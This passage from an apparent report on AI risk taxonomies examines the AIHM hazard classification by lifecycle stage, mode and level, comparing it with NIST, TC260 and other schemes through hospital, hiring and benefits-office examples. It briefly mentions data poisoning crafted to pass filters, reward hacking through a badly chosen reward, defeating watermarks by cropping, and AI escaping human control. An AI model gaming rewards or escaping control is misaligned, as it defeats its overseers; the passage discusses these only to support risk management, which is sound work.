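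Whether a hazard is classed as procedural or socio-technical affects what a team does. For a procedural hazard, a colleague reads the developers' account of what they decided to show users and why. For a socio-technical hazard, the team has to choose a metric and an acceptance criterion. It might show twenty users ten alarms each and count how often they recognise the false ones. This could reveal a confusing screen even if the document describing it looked fine.

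Data poisoning is a technical hazard in AIHM, although an attacker causes it. This makes sense if mode is about methods, since a team can scan the data for suspicious examples, remove them and retrain the model. (Some of the catalogues in a later section make malicious intent a separate category.) But intent does affect how far the team can trust a scan, because an attacker who knows how the filter works can design examples that pass it. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence against poisoning than against accidental errors, such as labelling mistakes by tired staff. The team also has to control who can add data, which has more to do with another hazard on the list, the choice of an untrustworthy data source. Schnitzer and colleagues class that hazard as procedural.

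### Does mode describe the hazard or the available methods?

These placements are hard partly because AIHM's definitions depend on both where a hazard comes from and whether anyone can measure it. For overfitting, both criteria lead to the same classification, because the problem lies in the model and is easy to measure. Incorrect labels usually come from people's mistakes, as procedural hazards do, but they are partly measurable, and Schnitzer and colleagues class them as technical. Bad data splitting also comes from people and is also partly measurable, yet they class it as procedural.

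NIST's drafts relied more clearly on measurement. In 2021, NIST counted a factor as technical if designers controlled it and could measure it by standard criteria, including criteria that might later become automatic. In 2022, NIST wrote that socio-technical characteristics "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". If mode depends on measurement, a new measurement tool could change a hazard's mode.

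Tools can change a hazard's mode, as with incorrect labels. Without special software, people find wrong labels by rereading a sample. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues recommend adding confident learning, which uses a separate model to estimate how the recorded labels relate to the true ones. The software flags examples with doubtful labels, and then a person corrects the labels or the team discards the examples.

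This automates part of the search, but it would probably not have helped the brake disc factory in the last section, where the contractor's staff labelled discs with hairline cracks as sound. Those labels are consistent, so a model that learned from them would tend to agree with them. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues note that neural networks can learn well despite random label errors, but that they are more likely to learn wrong patterns from systematic ones. The software may therefore be worst at finding the errors that matter most. Their method also requires a labelling process that follows quality guidelines, and labellers who have passed a test on them. It thus combines technical and procedural treatment for a single hazard, but the table they use to organise the work has a column for lifecycle stage and none for mode.

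Better tools would not move discriminatory bias in the same way, because software can already calculate every rate in the hiring example exactly. The employer's difficulty is deciding which rate matters. A legislature could make that value judgement instead by prescribing a metric and a threshold, and the employer would then only have to do the calculation.

Technical hazards need judgement as well, because someone has to decide how much overfitting or how many missed diagnoses to accept. NIST eventually dropped its classification. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) welcomed the change, called the old split confusing and agreed with NIST that all the characteristics of trustworthy AI involve human judgement. In the finished framework of 2023, NIST describes them all as socio-technical. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the finished framework when they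 define their socio-technical mode, but their scheme looks more like the drafts.

There is still a practical reason to keep the modes separate. If every hazard is classed as socio-technical, the label doesn't help a team decide which checks can run automatically every night and which need a meeting. The modes are a reasonably good guide to which method to try first, but they work badly if a team treats them as permission to ignore the other methods.

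### Sorting the remedies instead

AIHM's modes sort hazards by the kind of remedy they need, but researchers can also sort the remedies directly. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government reports, academic papers and proposed legislation. It defines mitigations as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk.

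They started with four of the documents and tried grouping the contents in several ways, such as by the actor responsible or the risk addressed. The best fit combined the AI lifecycle with a split between mitigations aimed at the model and those aimed at human behaviour. After three rounds of revision they had 4 categories and 23 subcategories, which covered all but 16 of the mitigations.

| Category | Mitigations | Examples | Nearest AIHM mode |
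|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing, data governance, monitoring after release | Technical and procedural |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers, assessment of effects on society | Mostly procedural |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | System documentation, incident reports, appeals by users | Procedural and socio-technical |
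| Technical and security | 101 | Protection against model theft, training on human feedback, content filters | Technical |
| Unclassified | 16 | Safety culture, avoiding hype | None |

The mitigation categories match the hazard modes only loosely. Only the technical and security category resembles a single mode, but many of its mitigations protect a finished model from theft or misuse, whereas AIHM's technical hazards are mostly faults in data and models. Remedies for those faults often belong to other categories. Testing for overfitting would fit under testing and auditing, checking data labels under data governance, and watching for drift under monitoring, all of which are operational processes.

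The technical category's 12% share therefore understates how much technical work the documents call for. Still, the figures are consistent with an observation in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) that proposals for managing AI risk are mainly qualitative, with processes for developers to follow and document.

The socio-technical mode has no category of its own. Assessments of an AI system's effects on society come under governance, users' rights to an explanation or an appeal come under transparency, and methods for aligning a model with human values come under technical measures. This is partly because "socio-technical" has two meanings. When Saeri and colleagues tried to split mitigations into technical and socio-technical, they asked whether a mitigation acts on the model or on people. In AIHM, a hazard is socio-technical if people need social values to assess and treat it. Retraining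 a hiring model to equalize its selection rates acts on the model, but in AIHM it treats a socio-technical hazard.

The counts depend heavily on the choice of documents. Two documents, from NIST and the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, and most of the collection concerns developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues warn that a common mitigation isn't necessarily an important one, and they did not assess whether the mitigations work.

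Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, extended the taxonomy to cover what people do after an AI system fails. They used a language model to extract responses from 9,705 entries in three collections of news about AI incidents, and added four categories and nine subcategories. The additions include withdrawing a feature, paying compensation, going to court, and denial, which occurs but doesn't reduce risk. AIHM's modes describe methods that a team can use on its own system, so they don't cover lawsuits or regulators' orders.

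Popchanovska and colleagues also tested how consistently people apply their 32 subcategories. Two annotators independently gave each of 300 records up to five labels, and they chose identical sets for only 81 records (27%). They often agreed in part, and about two thirds of the labels chosen by either annotator were chosen by both. Three modes leave less room for disagreement than 32 subcategories, but papers with the same lead author have put explainability in two different modes. Schnitzer and colleagues assigned the modes themselves and don't report whether other people would have made the same assignments. A team using AIHM could check this with little effort by having two people classify its hazards separately, and could use both kinds of method on any hazard where they disagree.

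## Hazard level: where a hazard sits and who must act

AIHM's third axis, hazard level, separates an AI system from the AI application around it. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The AI system is the software that must drive the car safely, and it may include several models, such as one that finds lanes and another that detects pedestrians. The AI application also includes the vehicle and its environment. They needed the second term because the proposed AI Act defined an AI system as software, while many systems also depend on hardware and surroundings.

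Suppose a self-driving car fails to notice a cyclist at dusk. If the training images show few cyclists in poor light, the hazard is in the AI system, and the developers can add images and retrain the model. If the car's computer is too slow to process the camera images in time, the hazard is in the application, and someone has to fit a faster computer. If nobody specified whether the car would drive at dusk, the hazard is also in the application, because it concerns the conditions the whole car must handle.

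### Who acts at each level

The level of a hazard shows where someone has to act, and Schnitzer and colleagues use it to infer who should act. The AI developer is mainly responsible for system-level hazards. Hazards that affect the whole application need a more diverse group, including domain experts. For the car, these experts might be vehicle engineers and people who know the local roads.

Schnitzer and colleagues place 19 of their 24 hazards at the system level. The other five, at the application level, are an inadequate description of the operational design domain, the wrong degree of automation, an inappropriate degree of transparency to users, missing hardware requirements, and operational data that differ from the test data.

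Even for system hazards, domain experts help the developer choose the relevant ones and business representatives help set the acceptance criteria, so the level mostly determines who leads. Discriminatory data bias is a system hazard, as are the other two socio-technical hazards. But in the last section's hiring example, the employer had to decide which measure of fairness to use. A team that looked only at the level might leave that decision to a data scientist, so it needs to check the mode as well.

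The boundary between the levels is unclear when data change. Schnitzer and colleagues count a mismatch between test data and operational data at deployment as an application hazard, but they place later data drift at the system level. Suppose developers train a self-driving car's model on pictures of dry streets. Snow is an application hazard if the company launches the car in January, but a system hazard if the company launches it in June and the snow arrives six months later. In both cases the developers could retrain the model, and the operator could keep the car off snowy roads.

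A hazard's level doesn't measure its severity, so a system hazard can kill a pedestrian and an application hazard may only annoy a user. The levels are also unrelated to the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, which classify whole systems, largely by their use. A tool that screens CVs is high-risk under the Act and a spam filter usually isn't, but either can have hazards at both AIHM levels.

### A confident falsehood at two levels

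Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion on generative AI to the 2023 framework, calls this confabulation, though many people call it hallucination. It happens because language models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, and a likely word can make a sentence false.

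*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) gives the example of a tool that invents a test result when summarising a meeting between a doctor and a patient. Suppose a hospital buys such a tool from a software company, which built it on another company's language model. A summary lists a patient's potassium as normal, although nobody measured it. Another doctor reads the summary and prescribes a drug that raises potassium, which could be dangerous if the patient's level is already high.

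AIHM has no entry for confident falsehoods, probably because the power-grid fault detector behind the list doesn't generate text. The nearest system hazard is "uncertainty concerns", which applies when a system gives no confidence level with its output, or gives a wrong one. The developers can test for this by collecting statements that the tool marks as 95% certain and counting how many are true. If 800 out of 1,000 are true, the stated confidence is 15 percentage points too high. The developers can then correct the confidence scores, or have the tool leave out statements with low scores.

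The closest match among the application hazards is an inappropriate degree of transparency to end users. Doctors and interface designers could treat it by linking each statement in the summary to the part of the recording it came from. A doctor who clicked on the potassium result would then find that nobody had mentioned it in the recording.

The hospital needs to consider the two hazards together, because a better model can make its readers less careful. NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI as it becomes more reliable, and that this excessive deference, called automation bias, can make confabulation more dangerous. The share of summaries that mislead a doctor is

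P(misled) = P(invented result) × P(doctor misses it | invented result)

Suppose 2% of summaries contain an invented result, and wary doctors miss one in ten of these. Then 2 summaries in 1,000 mislead a doctor. The developers reduce the error rate to 0.5%, but the doctors come to trust the model and now miss six in ten of the errors. Now 3 summaries in 1,000 mislead a doctor, even though the model makes a quarter as many errors. The developers couldn't discover this by testing the software alone.

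### Evaluating the same risk at three layers

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators study the AI system and its technical parts, including its training data, outputs and filters, in isolation. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens when people use the system, and for whom it works well. At the systemic impact layer, they study its effects on society, the economy and the environment. Each layer adds context, and Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argue that context determines whether a capability causes harm.

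AIHM gives each hazard a single level, while Weidinger and colleagues evaluate the same risk at every layer. In their misinformation example, evaluators at the capability layer can check a model's statements against a source such as Wikipedia. But accuracy alone doesn't show how likely an output is to mislead people. A realistic video of a cat scuba diving is false, but few people would believe it. So evaluators also need to measure how credible the outputs are.

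At the human interaction layer, experimenters test whether people believe the falsehoods and change their views. They can also test remedies, some of which have side effects. For example, labelling some content as fake can make people more likely to believe unlabelled content, whether true or false.

At the systemic layer, researchers can measure how much false synthetic content circulates and whether public trust in the media is falling. These effects take time to appear, so direct measurements come too late to prevent the first harms. Forecasts and small pilot studies provide earlier but less certain evidence. A pilot of an AI tool in one hospital, for instance, may miss effects that appear only when every hospital uses it.

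Evaluators don't have to study the layers in order. Before release, they can inspect training data, run psychology experiments and study the economic effects of similar technologies. The boundaries between layers are gradual. Someone who tries to make the hospital's tool produce false records learns about both the model's weaknesses and the effort a malicious user would need.

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for capability evaluations to the AI developer. They think companies building applications are best placed to study human interaction, and that governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact. These roles overlap. If a company adapts the model for its application, it should test the parts it changes. Its records of how people use the product can also help outsiders study wider effects.

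A review found that most of the generative AI evaluations known to the reviewers in October 2023 were at the capability layer. The shortage of evaluations at the other two layers may have eased since. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why people label the same text differently, still uses the three layers and repeats that capability tests alone cannot establish real-world harm.

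### NIST's scopes and China's risk classes

In its 2024 document, NIST describes four dimensions along which the risks of generative AI vary:

- **Lifecycle stage** runs from design to decommissioning.
- **Scope** is the model or system, the application, or the ecosystem, which means anything beyond a single system or organisation.
- **Source** may be the model's design, training or operation, its inputs or outputs, human behaviour, or the interaction between people and the system.
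- **Time scale** separates sudden harms from slow ones. A fake intimate image can distress someone at once, while disinformation may erode trust in public institutions over years.

Scope is the closest match to AIHM's level, and NIST notes that risks at different scopes may need different remedies, but it doesn't place its 12 risks on these dimensions. In a footnote, NIST suggests one possible grouping into technical risks, misuse by humans and societal risks, and notes that some risks cut across the groups. Confabulation comes under technical risks, while over-reliance comes under misuse, as part of "human-AI configuration". This puts a doctor who trusts a false summary in the same group as a criminal who forges one, which could lead the hospital to blame the doctor when the design of the screen encouraged the mistake.

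The Chinese standards committee TC260 starts from a different distinction, between risks inherent in the technology and risks in its use. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) had only these two classes. The 2025 version added a third for wider effects on society and the environment, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The committee released the current version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

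TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes. Inherent risks come from weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the software environment. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly, excessively or maliciously. Secondary risks include effects on social structures, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

The inherent class is wider than AIHM's system level. TC260 counts a faulty chip as an inherent risk because the chip is part of the technology, while Schnitzer and colleagues treat hardware requirements as an application matter because hardware isn't software. But TC260 puts planning errors by AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in the application class, even when a limitation in the agent's design causes them. The agent's developer would have to fix such a limitation, so the class alone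 doesn't show who should act.

TC260 lists hallucination first among the inherent risks and attributes it partly to the limits of statistical decision-making. It lists hallucination again in the application class, as a possible cause of injury when AI controls machines in factories, surgery or transport. Listing it twice is useful because the developer can make errors rarer, while the people running the machine can limit the damage they cause.

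TC260 deals with severity and responsibility separately from its three classes. It grades risks by where people use the AI, how advanced it is and how widely they use it. It also has separate guidelines for model developers, for those who build and deploy applications, for operators and for users.

The table places the hospital's invented test result in each scheme. The actions are examples of what each placement suggests.

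| Scheme | Level | The problem at this level | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnitzer and colleagues | AI system | The tool's confidence score is missing or wrong | The developers test and correct the score |
| | AI application | Doctors can't see where a statement came from | Doctors and designers add links to the recording |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability | The model invents results | The model's developer measures how often this happens |
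| | Human interaction | Doctors believe the invented results | The software company tests doctors with planted errors |
| | Systemic impact | False results spread between hospitals' records | Health authorities check samples of records across the country |
| NIST | Model or system | The model confabulates | The developers set a minimum accuracy for release |
| | Application | Doctors prescribe drugs on the basis of summaries | The hospital requires them to check the original result |
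| | Ecosystem | Many hospitals depend on the same model | Health authorities look for shared errors and keep alternatives available |
| TC260 | Inherent | The model hallucinates | The model's developer improves the data and training |
| | Application | The hospital uses the tool where an error can injure someone | The hospital restricts its use |
| | Secondary | Patients stop trusting medical records | The government sets rules for correcting records and telling patients |

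The four schemes lead to similar work on the model, but they differ more on what to do at the hospital. Someone using Weidinger and colleagues' scheme would run an experiment with doctors, while someone using TC260's might first ask whether the hospital should use the tool for this purpose.

### Suppliers and deploying organisations

AIHM makes "the AI developer" mainly responsible for system hazards, but the hospital's tool has at least two developers. The software company wrote the instructions and the interface, while its supplier trained the language model. If the fault is in the training data, the software company may be unable to see it, let alone correct it. (A later section covers the supply of general-purpose models.)

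To help find people who might know more about a hazard, Sheh and Geappen divide the AI supply chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and list the roles within each. The roles for data are creators, who record or label it; hosts, who store it; aggregators, who define collections; and users, who choose collections for purposes such as training. One organisation can have several roles.

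This gives the hospital a list of people to ask about the invented potassium result. The model's supplier may know whether the training data included outdated textbooks or medical fiction. The software company knows what instructions it gave the model. If the tool looks up old records, the hospital's IT staff can check whether it retrieved another patient's result.

Sheh and Geappen compare this to food safety. Manufacturers record the batch numbers of their ingredients so that they can recall only the affected products when a supplier finds contamination. A model supplier that discovers a bad dataset would similarly need to know which models used it and which products contain those models.

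Faults are probably harder to trace in AI than in food, where a laboratory can find bacteria in a single ingredient. When an AI system invents a test result, the error may have no single source. Sheh and Geappen note that risks from different suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to work out, and NIST warns that a system's behaviour can be difficult to attribute to one component. The combination can fail even when every part works as its maker intended, as a later section discusses. The hospital might question every supplier and still not find the cause.

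The software company can still limit the damage. NIST suggests that buyers check suppliers against databases of past incidents and use contracts that set quality standards and let them evaluate the supplier's processes. A small company may not be able to get such terms from a large model supplier, but it can test each new version of the model itself, block summaries that mention results missing from the recording, or change suppliers.

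TC260's inherent class includes both faulty third-party components and foreign restrictions on the supply of chips and software. A model's developer can replace a faulty software library but can't lift an export ban. The class therefore doesn't identify who can act on a supply problem, and someone still has to work that out for each one.

AIHM also doesn't distinguish the organisation that deploys the system from the domain experts who advise the developer. A doctor who works for the software company can help design the summary, but only the hospital can decide which wards use it, train the staff and give them time to check the results. If the hospital cuts that time, the risk rises even if the software stays the same.

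An organisation can deploy AI without knowing it. In one of Sheh and Geappen's examples, a tablet update adds an AI-assisted keyboard that influences what staff enter in patient records. The hospital would not have asked domain experts to assess the keyboard, because nobody there decided to introduce it. To catch such cases, the hospital needs to keep a list of its software and find out what each update changes. Sheh and Geappen argue that end users usually bear the most risk from the AI supply chain, although they have the least information and power to control it.

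### Effects on society

An AIHM application extends only as far as its operating environment, so the scheme has no level for harm that builds up across many applications. NIST gives an example of such harm in algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same model and can all fail in the same way.

Suppose a patient asks two hospitals whether it is safe to combine two drugs, and each hospital's tool gives the wrong answer in 1% of such cases. If the errors are independent, both tools are wrong in 1 case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If both hospitals use the same model and it makes the same mistakes in both places, both are wrong in 1 case in 100, so a second opinion adds nothing. Each tool's error rate is 1% either way, so both could meet their hospitals' acceptance criteria.

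False information can also spread through several organisations before anyone corrects it. In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. None of the organisations involved could have controlled the whole sequence. The image generator's developer might have added a watermark, a hidden signal that marks an image as synthetic, but Weidinger and colleagues note that people can defeat watermarks by resizing or cropping the image. Twitter could have slowed its spread, and the news outlets could have checked the story before publishing it.

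Measuring such effects takes data from far outside a single project. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues on whether generative AI systems reduce the knowledge that people share publicly. The study compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different levels of access to one such system. A developer testing its own model would not have the data for this comparison.

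Adding a societal level to AIHM would give a team somewhere to record these problems, but the definition of a hazard would also have to change. AIHM counts only causes of lost functionality as hazards, and a tool can work as intended in every hospital while making them all dependent on one supplier. The team also couldn't address most of the problems it recorded. A hospital can report which model it uses and what errors it finds, but a health ministry or regulator would have to collect these reports and work out how many hospitals would fail together.

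## The 24 hazards placed on the three axes

The table lists every AIHM hazard in plain words. Stage 1 is scoping, 2 is data collection and preparation, 3 is modelling, 4 is evaluation and deployment, and 5 is monitoring and maintenance. The last column shows how many works Schnitzer and colleagues cite for each hazard.

| No. | Hazard | Stages | Mode | Level | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
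| 1 | Inadequate description of the operating conditions | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| 2 | Wrong degree of automation | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| 3 | Inadequate planning of performance requirements | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| 4 | Insufficient documentation of development | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System | 3 |
| 5 | Wrong degree of transparency to users | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
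| 6 | Missing hardware requirements | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application | 2 |
| 7 | Untrustworthy data source | 2 | Procedural | System | 1 |
| 8 | Poor understanding of the data | 2, 3 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| 9 | Discriminatory bias in the data | 2 | Socio-technical | System | 2 |
| 10 | Harm to users' data privacy | 2 | Socio-technical | System | 2 |
| 11 | Incorrect data labels | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
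| 12 | Data poisoning | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| 13 | Too few data, or data unlike those in operation | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| 14 | Unrealistic synthetic data | 2 | Technical | System | 2 |
| 15 | Inappropriate data splitting | 2 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| 16 | Poor choices in model design | 1, 3 | Procedural | System | 2 |
| 17 | Overfitting or underfitting | 3 | Technical | System | 2 |
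| 18 | Lack of explainability | 3 | Socio-technical | System | 4 |
| 19 | Unreliability in rare or ambiguous cases | 3 | Technical | System | 3 |
| 20 | Lack of robustness to small changes in the input | 3 | Technical | System | 4 |
| 21 | Missing or wrong confidence estimates | 3 | Technical | System | 2 |
| 22 | Operational data that differ from the test data | 4 | Technical | Application | 1 |
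| 23 | Data drift | 5 | Technical | System | 4 |
| 24 | Concept drift | 5 | Technical | System | 3 |

### How the list came together

Schnitzer and colleagues cite 21 works for the 24 hazards. For 18 of the hazards, they cite at least one of the same four works: Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of risk of AI systems*, a paper by Willers and colleagues on deep learning in safety-critical perception, an ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI, and a survey of practical AI safety methods by Houben and colleagues.

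Schnitzer and colleagues built the list around the neural network in their power-grid fault detector, so it has no entry for contradictory rules in a hand-programmed system, although the draft AI Act they cite counted such systems as AI. It also has no entry for a badly chosen reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and may find a way to collect the reward without doing the job. A team could put a badly chosen reward under performance requirements or model design, but neither entry would prompt the team to look for it.

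The choice of project may also explain why only three hazards are socio-technical. The detector reads voltages and currents, so its developers had little reason to think about how it might treat different groups of people.

Schnitzer and colleagues planned to extend the list by studying more uses of AI. In the 2024 follow-up, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues recommend adding new concerns whenever someone finds them, but they start from the 2023 list for a driverless train and don't publish a longer one.

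### What the counts show

The list has 11 technical, 10 procedural and 3 socio-technical hazards. Eight of these 24 hazards are assigned to more than one lifecycle stage, so the next table has 40 entries.

| Mode and level | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural, system | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Procedural, application | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Technical, system | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
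| Technical, application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Socio-technical, system | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Socio-technical, application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All hazards | 7 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

All eight hazards that span several stages are procedural. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If someone shuffled the mode labels among the 24 hazards, the chance that all eight would come out procedural is

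C(10, 8) / C(24, 8) = 45 / 735,471

or about 1 in 16,000. So stage and mode are not independent axes. A team that knows a hazard has several stage numbers already knows its mode, and a team in the scoping stage will find only procedural hazards.

Some of this reflects how AI projects work. At scoping there is usually no data or model to measure, so people can only check each other's decisions. They can also reopen a decision about automation at any later stage. But some of it seems to come from the numbering. Procedural hazards tend to get a number for every stage where the decision matters, while technical hazards get one only for the stage where they arise. For instance, lack of robustness is numbered only 3, although retraining during maintenance can make a robust model fragile again.

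Six hazards are numbered for stage 4, when the team runs its final tests. Five are procedural, and the sixth is the mismatch between test data and operational data. A team that selects hazards only by number would spend much of its final evaluation reading colleagues' justifications, and the list would not prompt it to retest robustness or confidence estimates.

The 24 hazards occupy only 13 different placements on the three axes, and 17 of them share a placement with at least one other hazard. For example, incorrect labels, data poisoning, poor data representation and unrealistic synthetic data are all technical system hazards of stage 2, although they need different treatments.

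### The empty combinations

Five stages, three modes and two levels give 30 possible combinations, and the 24 hazards fall into 15 of them. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) suggests that gaps in a classification of mobile apps could show developers where to look for new apps. Gaps in AIHM might similarly point to hazards that nobody has looked for, but some combinations may be empty because no such hazard is possible.

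Technical hazards at the scoping stage come closest to being impossible, because there is no AI system yet to have a fault such as overfitting. The exception is a project that starts from a model someone else has trained. That model's faults are present from the first day, and the team can test for them before settling the scope.

Other gaps look like oversights. No procedural application hazard has the number 3, yet developers often choose the model's size during modelling, and a larger model may need a faster computer than the one in the car. Adding a 3 to the hardware entry would fill the gap.

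Technical system hazards are also missing from stage 4, although putting a model into use can damage it. Engineers may store a model's weights with fewer digits to fit it onto a small device, which can make it less accurate. The software that runs a model can also introduce faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025. At first the company had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from normal variation in feedback. Bugs like these could be classified as technical system hazards at stage 4, or placed with drift at stage 5. Drift monitoring might miss them, because neither the inputs nor the right answers have changed.

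Number 22 is the only technical hazard at the application level, partly because AIHM treats problems with sensors as problems with data. If a camera is out of focus during data collection, or its lens gets scratched during operation, the developers will see poor data or data drift, which are both system hazards. Replacing a scratched lens works better than retraining the model. At the modelling stage, technical hazards at the application level are probably just rare, because the team works mostly with software then.

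Socio-technical system hazards could easily occur outside stages 2 and 3. During scoping, a hospital that wants to identify its sickest patients might decide to predict which patients will cost the most, and so overlook people who can't afford treatment. During evaluation, the test set may contain too few people from some group for testers to notice that the model fails them. During operation, a model that was initially fair may become unfair as the pool of applicants changes from year to year.

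### Socio-technical hazards at the application level

The largest gap is the last row of the second table, where all five stages are empty. This could be chance, since the list has only three socio-technical hazards and five application hazards, and a random shuffle would leave the row empty 48% of the time. The gap also depends on one disputed label. If transparency to users were classed as socio-technical, as its dependence on what users understand suggests, three of the five cells would be filled.

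The better reason to think something is missing is that examples are easy to find. Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that flags suspicious claims, and a caseworker has to confirm each flag.

- **Scoping:** The office allows two minutes per case, too little to disagree with the tool.
- **Data collection and preparation:** Caseworkers know that the tool will learn from their decisions, so they start refusing borderline claims to be safe.
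- **Modelling:** The developers choose a threshold that produces hundreds of flags a day, and nobody asks the caseworkers how many they can examine properly.
- **Evaluation and deployment:** The office tests the tool with unhurried volunteers, who catch errors that busy staff would miss.
- **Monitoring and maintenance:** After two years, few caseworkers remember how to assess a claim without the tool.

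Software can count flags and overturned decisions, but people have to judge how much scrutiny a claimant is owed. The office would also have to change the work around the software, which developers can't do by retraining the model.

Reports of real incidents support adding such hazards. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 reviewed cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to identify six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. These cases were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms by sorting 200 randomly chosen incidents. Two of the mechanisms fit the empty row: failures of human oversight, where people and machines fail as a team, and integration harm, an unintended consequence of using AI in a particular setting. Hoffmann warns that measures aimed only at models could neglect both. The database relies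 on journalists, so it may contain too few cases of integration harm, which is rarely spectacular.

When the software works as planned, integration harm falls outside AIHM's definition of a hazard, but over-reliance still meets it. If the benefits office counts on caseworkers to catch errors, their check is part of how the application should work, and that check fails when they approve everything.

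Gradual loss of skill is harder to find in incident reports, since no single event marks it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to generate scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took part in 2,078 real job tasks. Of the 8,356 scenarios, 1,782 (21%) were about workers gradually losing their abilities. Most of these involved people who stop questioning or checking the agent's output, and almost all of the 1,782 (97%) involved an agent helping a worker rather than replacing one.

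The prompt told the model to consider how people interact with agents, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. But 45 workers rated scenarios from their own occupations at an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, which is enough reason to check for fading skills. The EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight point to risk sources in the same region, as a later section explains.

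### What a good classification needs

Filling the gaps would make the list longer, but not necessarily easier to use. Nickerson and colleagues ask whether a classification is useful for its purpose, rather than trying to define the best one. They list five conditions for usefulness: the classification should be concise, distinguish its objects well enough, cover them all, allow additions, and explain something about them. They admit that these conditions may not be sufficient and that the surest test is whether people use the classification.

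Nickerson and colleagues' formal definition is stricter and requires every object to have exactly one value on each axis. Eight of AIHM's hazards break this rule because they have several stages. A simple fix is to treat each row of Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues' table as an object, since the table gives a hazard a separate row for each stage it affects. This makes 40 objects, each with one stage, one mode and one level. AIHM already meets another of Nickerson and colleagues' conditions, that every value on an axis must be used. This condition applies to single values, so the 15 empty combinations don't violate it.

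*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which classifies people who might use AI to cause harm, checks its taxonomy against each of the eight objective and five subjective conditions from Nickerson and colleagues. This is good practice, although people may be generous when they assess their own classification. For AIHM, it seems most useful to test whether the rules are clear, whether the list covers what goes wrong, and whether different people classify the same hazard the same way.

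A classification needs rules for what counts as one hazard as well as for where each hazard goes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) splits a risk into two entries if assessing it takes two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. This rule produced 70 entries. Applied to AIHM, it would keep data drift and concept drift separate because they need different checks. It would probably split lack of explainability, because explanations for developers and for users need different tests. Schnitzer and colleagues define their axes but give no rule for splitting or merging hazards.

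La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify five risks each, using three taxonomies. The workers found a suitable category at least 96% of the time with every taxonomy. But with the AI Risk Repository's seven-domain taxonomy, 52% of the choices fell into a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A category that broad fits almost any risk but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. AIHM's system level has a similar weakness, since it holds 19 of the 24 hazards.

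The literature search gives AIHM's coverage some support, but Schnitzer and colleagues didn't check the list against failures from outside their project. A team could do this by taking a random sample of incidents, as Hoffmann did, and trying to match each one to an entry on the list. Incidents that match no entry would show which hazards to add.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists seven quality criteria, including reliability, which means agreement between coders. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes a simple way to check it, in which two annotators classify every incident independently and others review their work. Schnitzer and colleagues report no such check for stage, mode or level.

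Anyone who runs such a check on AIHM should allow for lucky agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, does this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> expected by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

If two people each assigned 19 hazards to the system level and 5 to the application level at random, they would agree on 67% of hazards on average, because (19/24)² + (5/24)² = 0.67. For mode, whose three categories contain 11, 10 and 3 hazards, they would agree on 40%. If two people in a real check agreed on 80% of hazards on both axes, kappa would be 0.67 for mode but only 0.39 for level.

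## Using the classification: a power-grid fault detector and a driverless train

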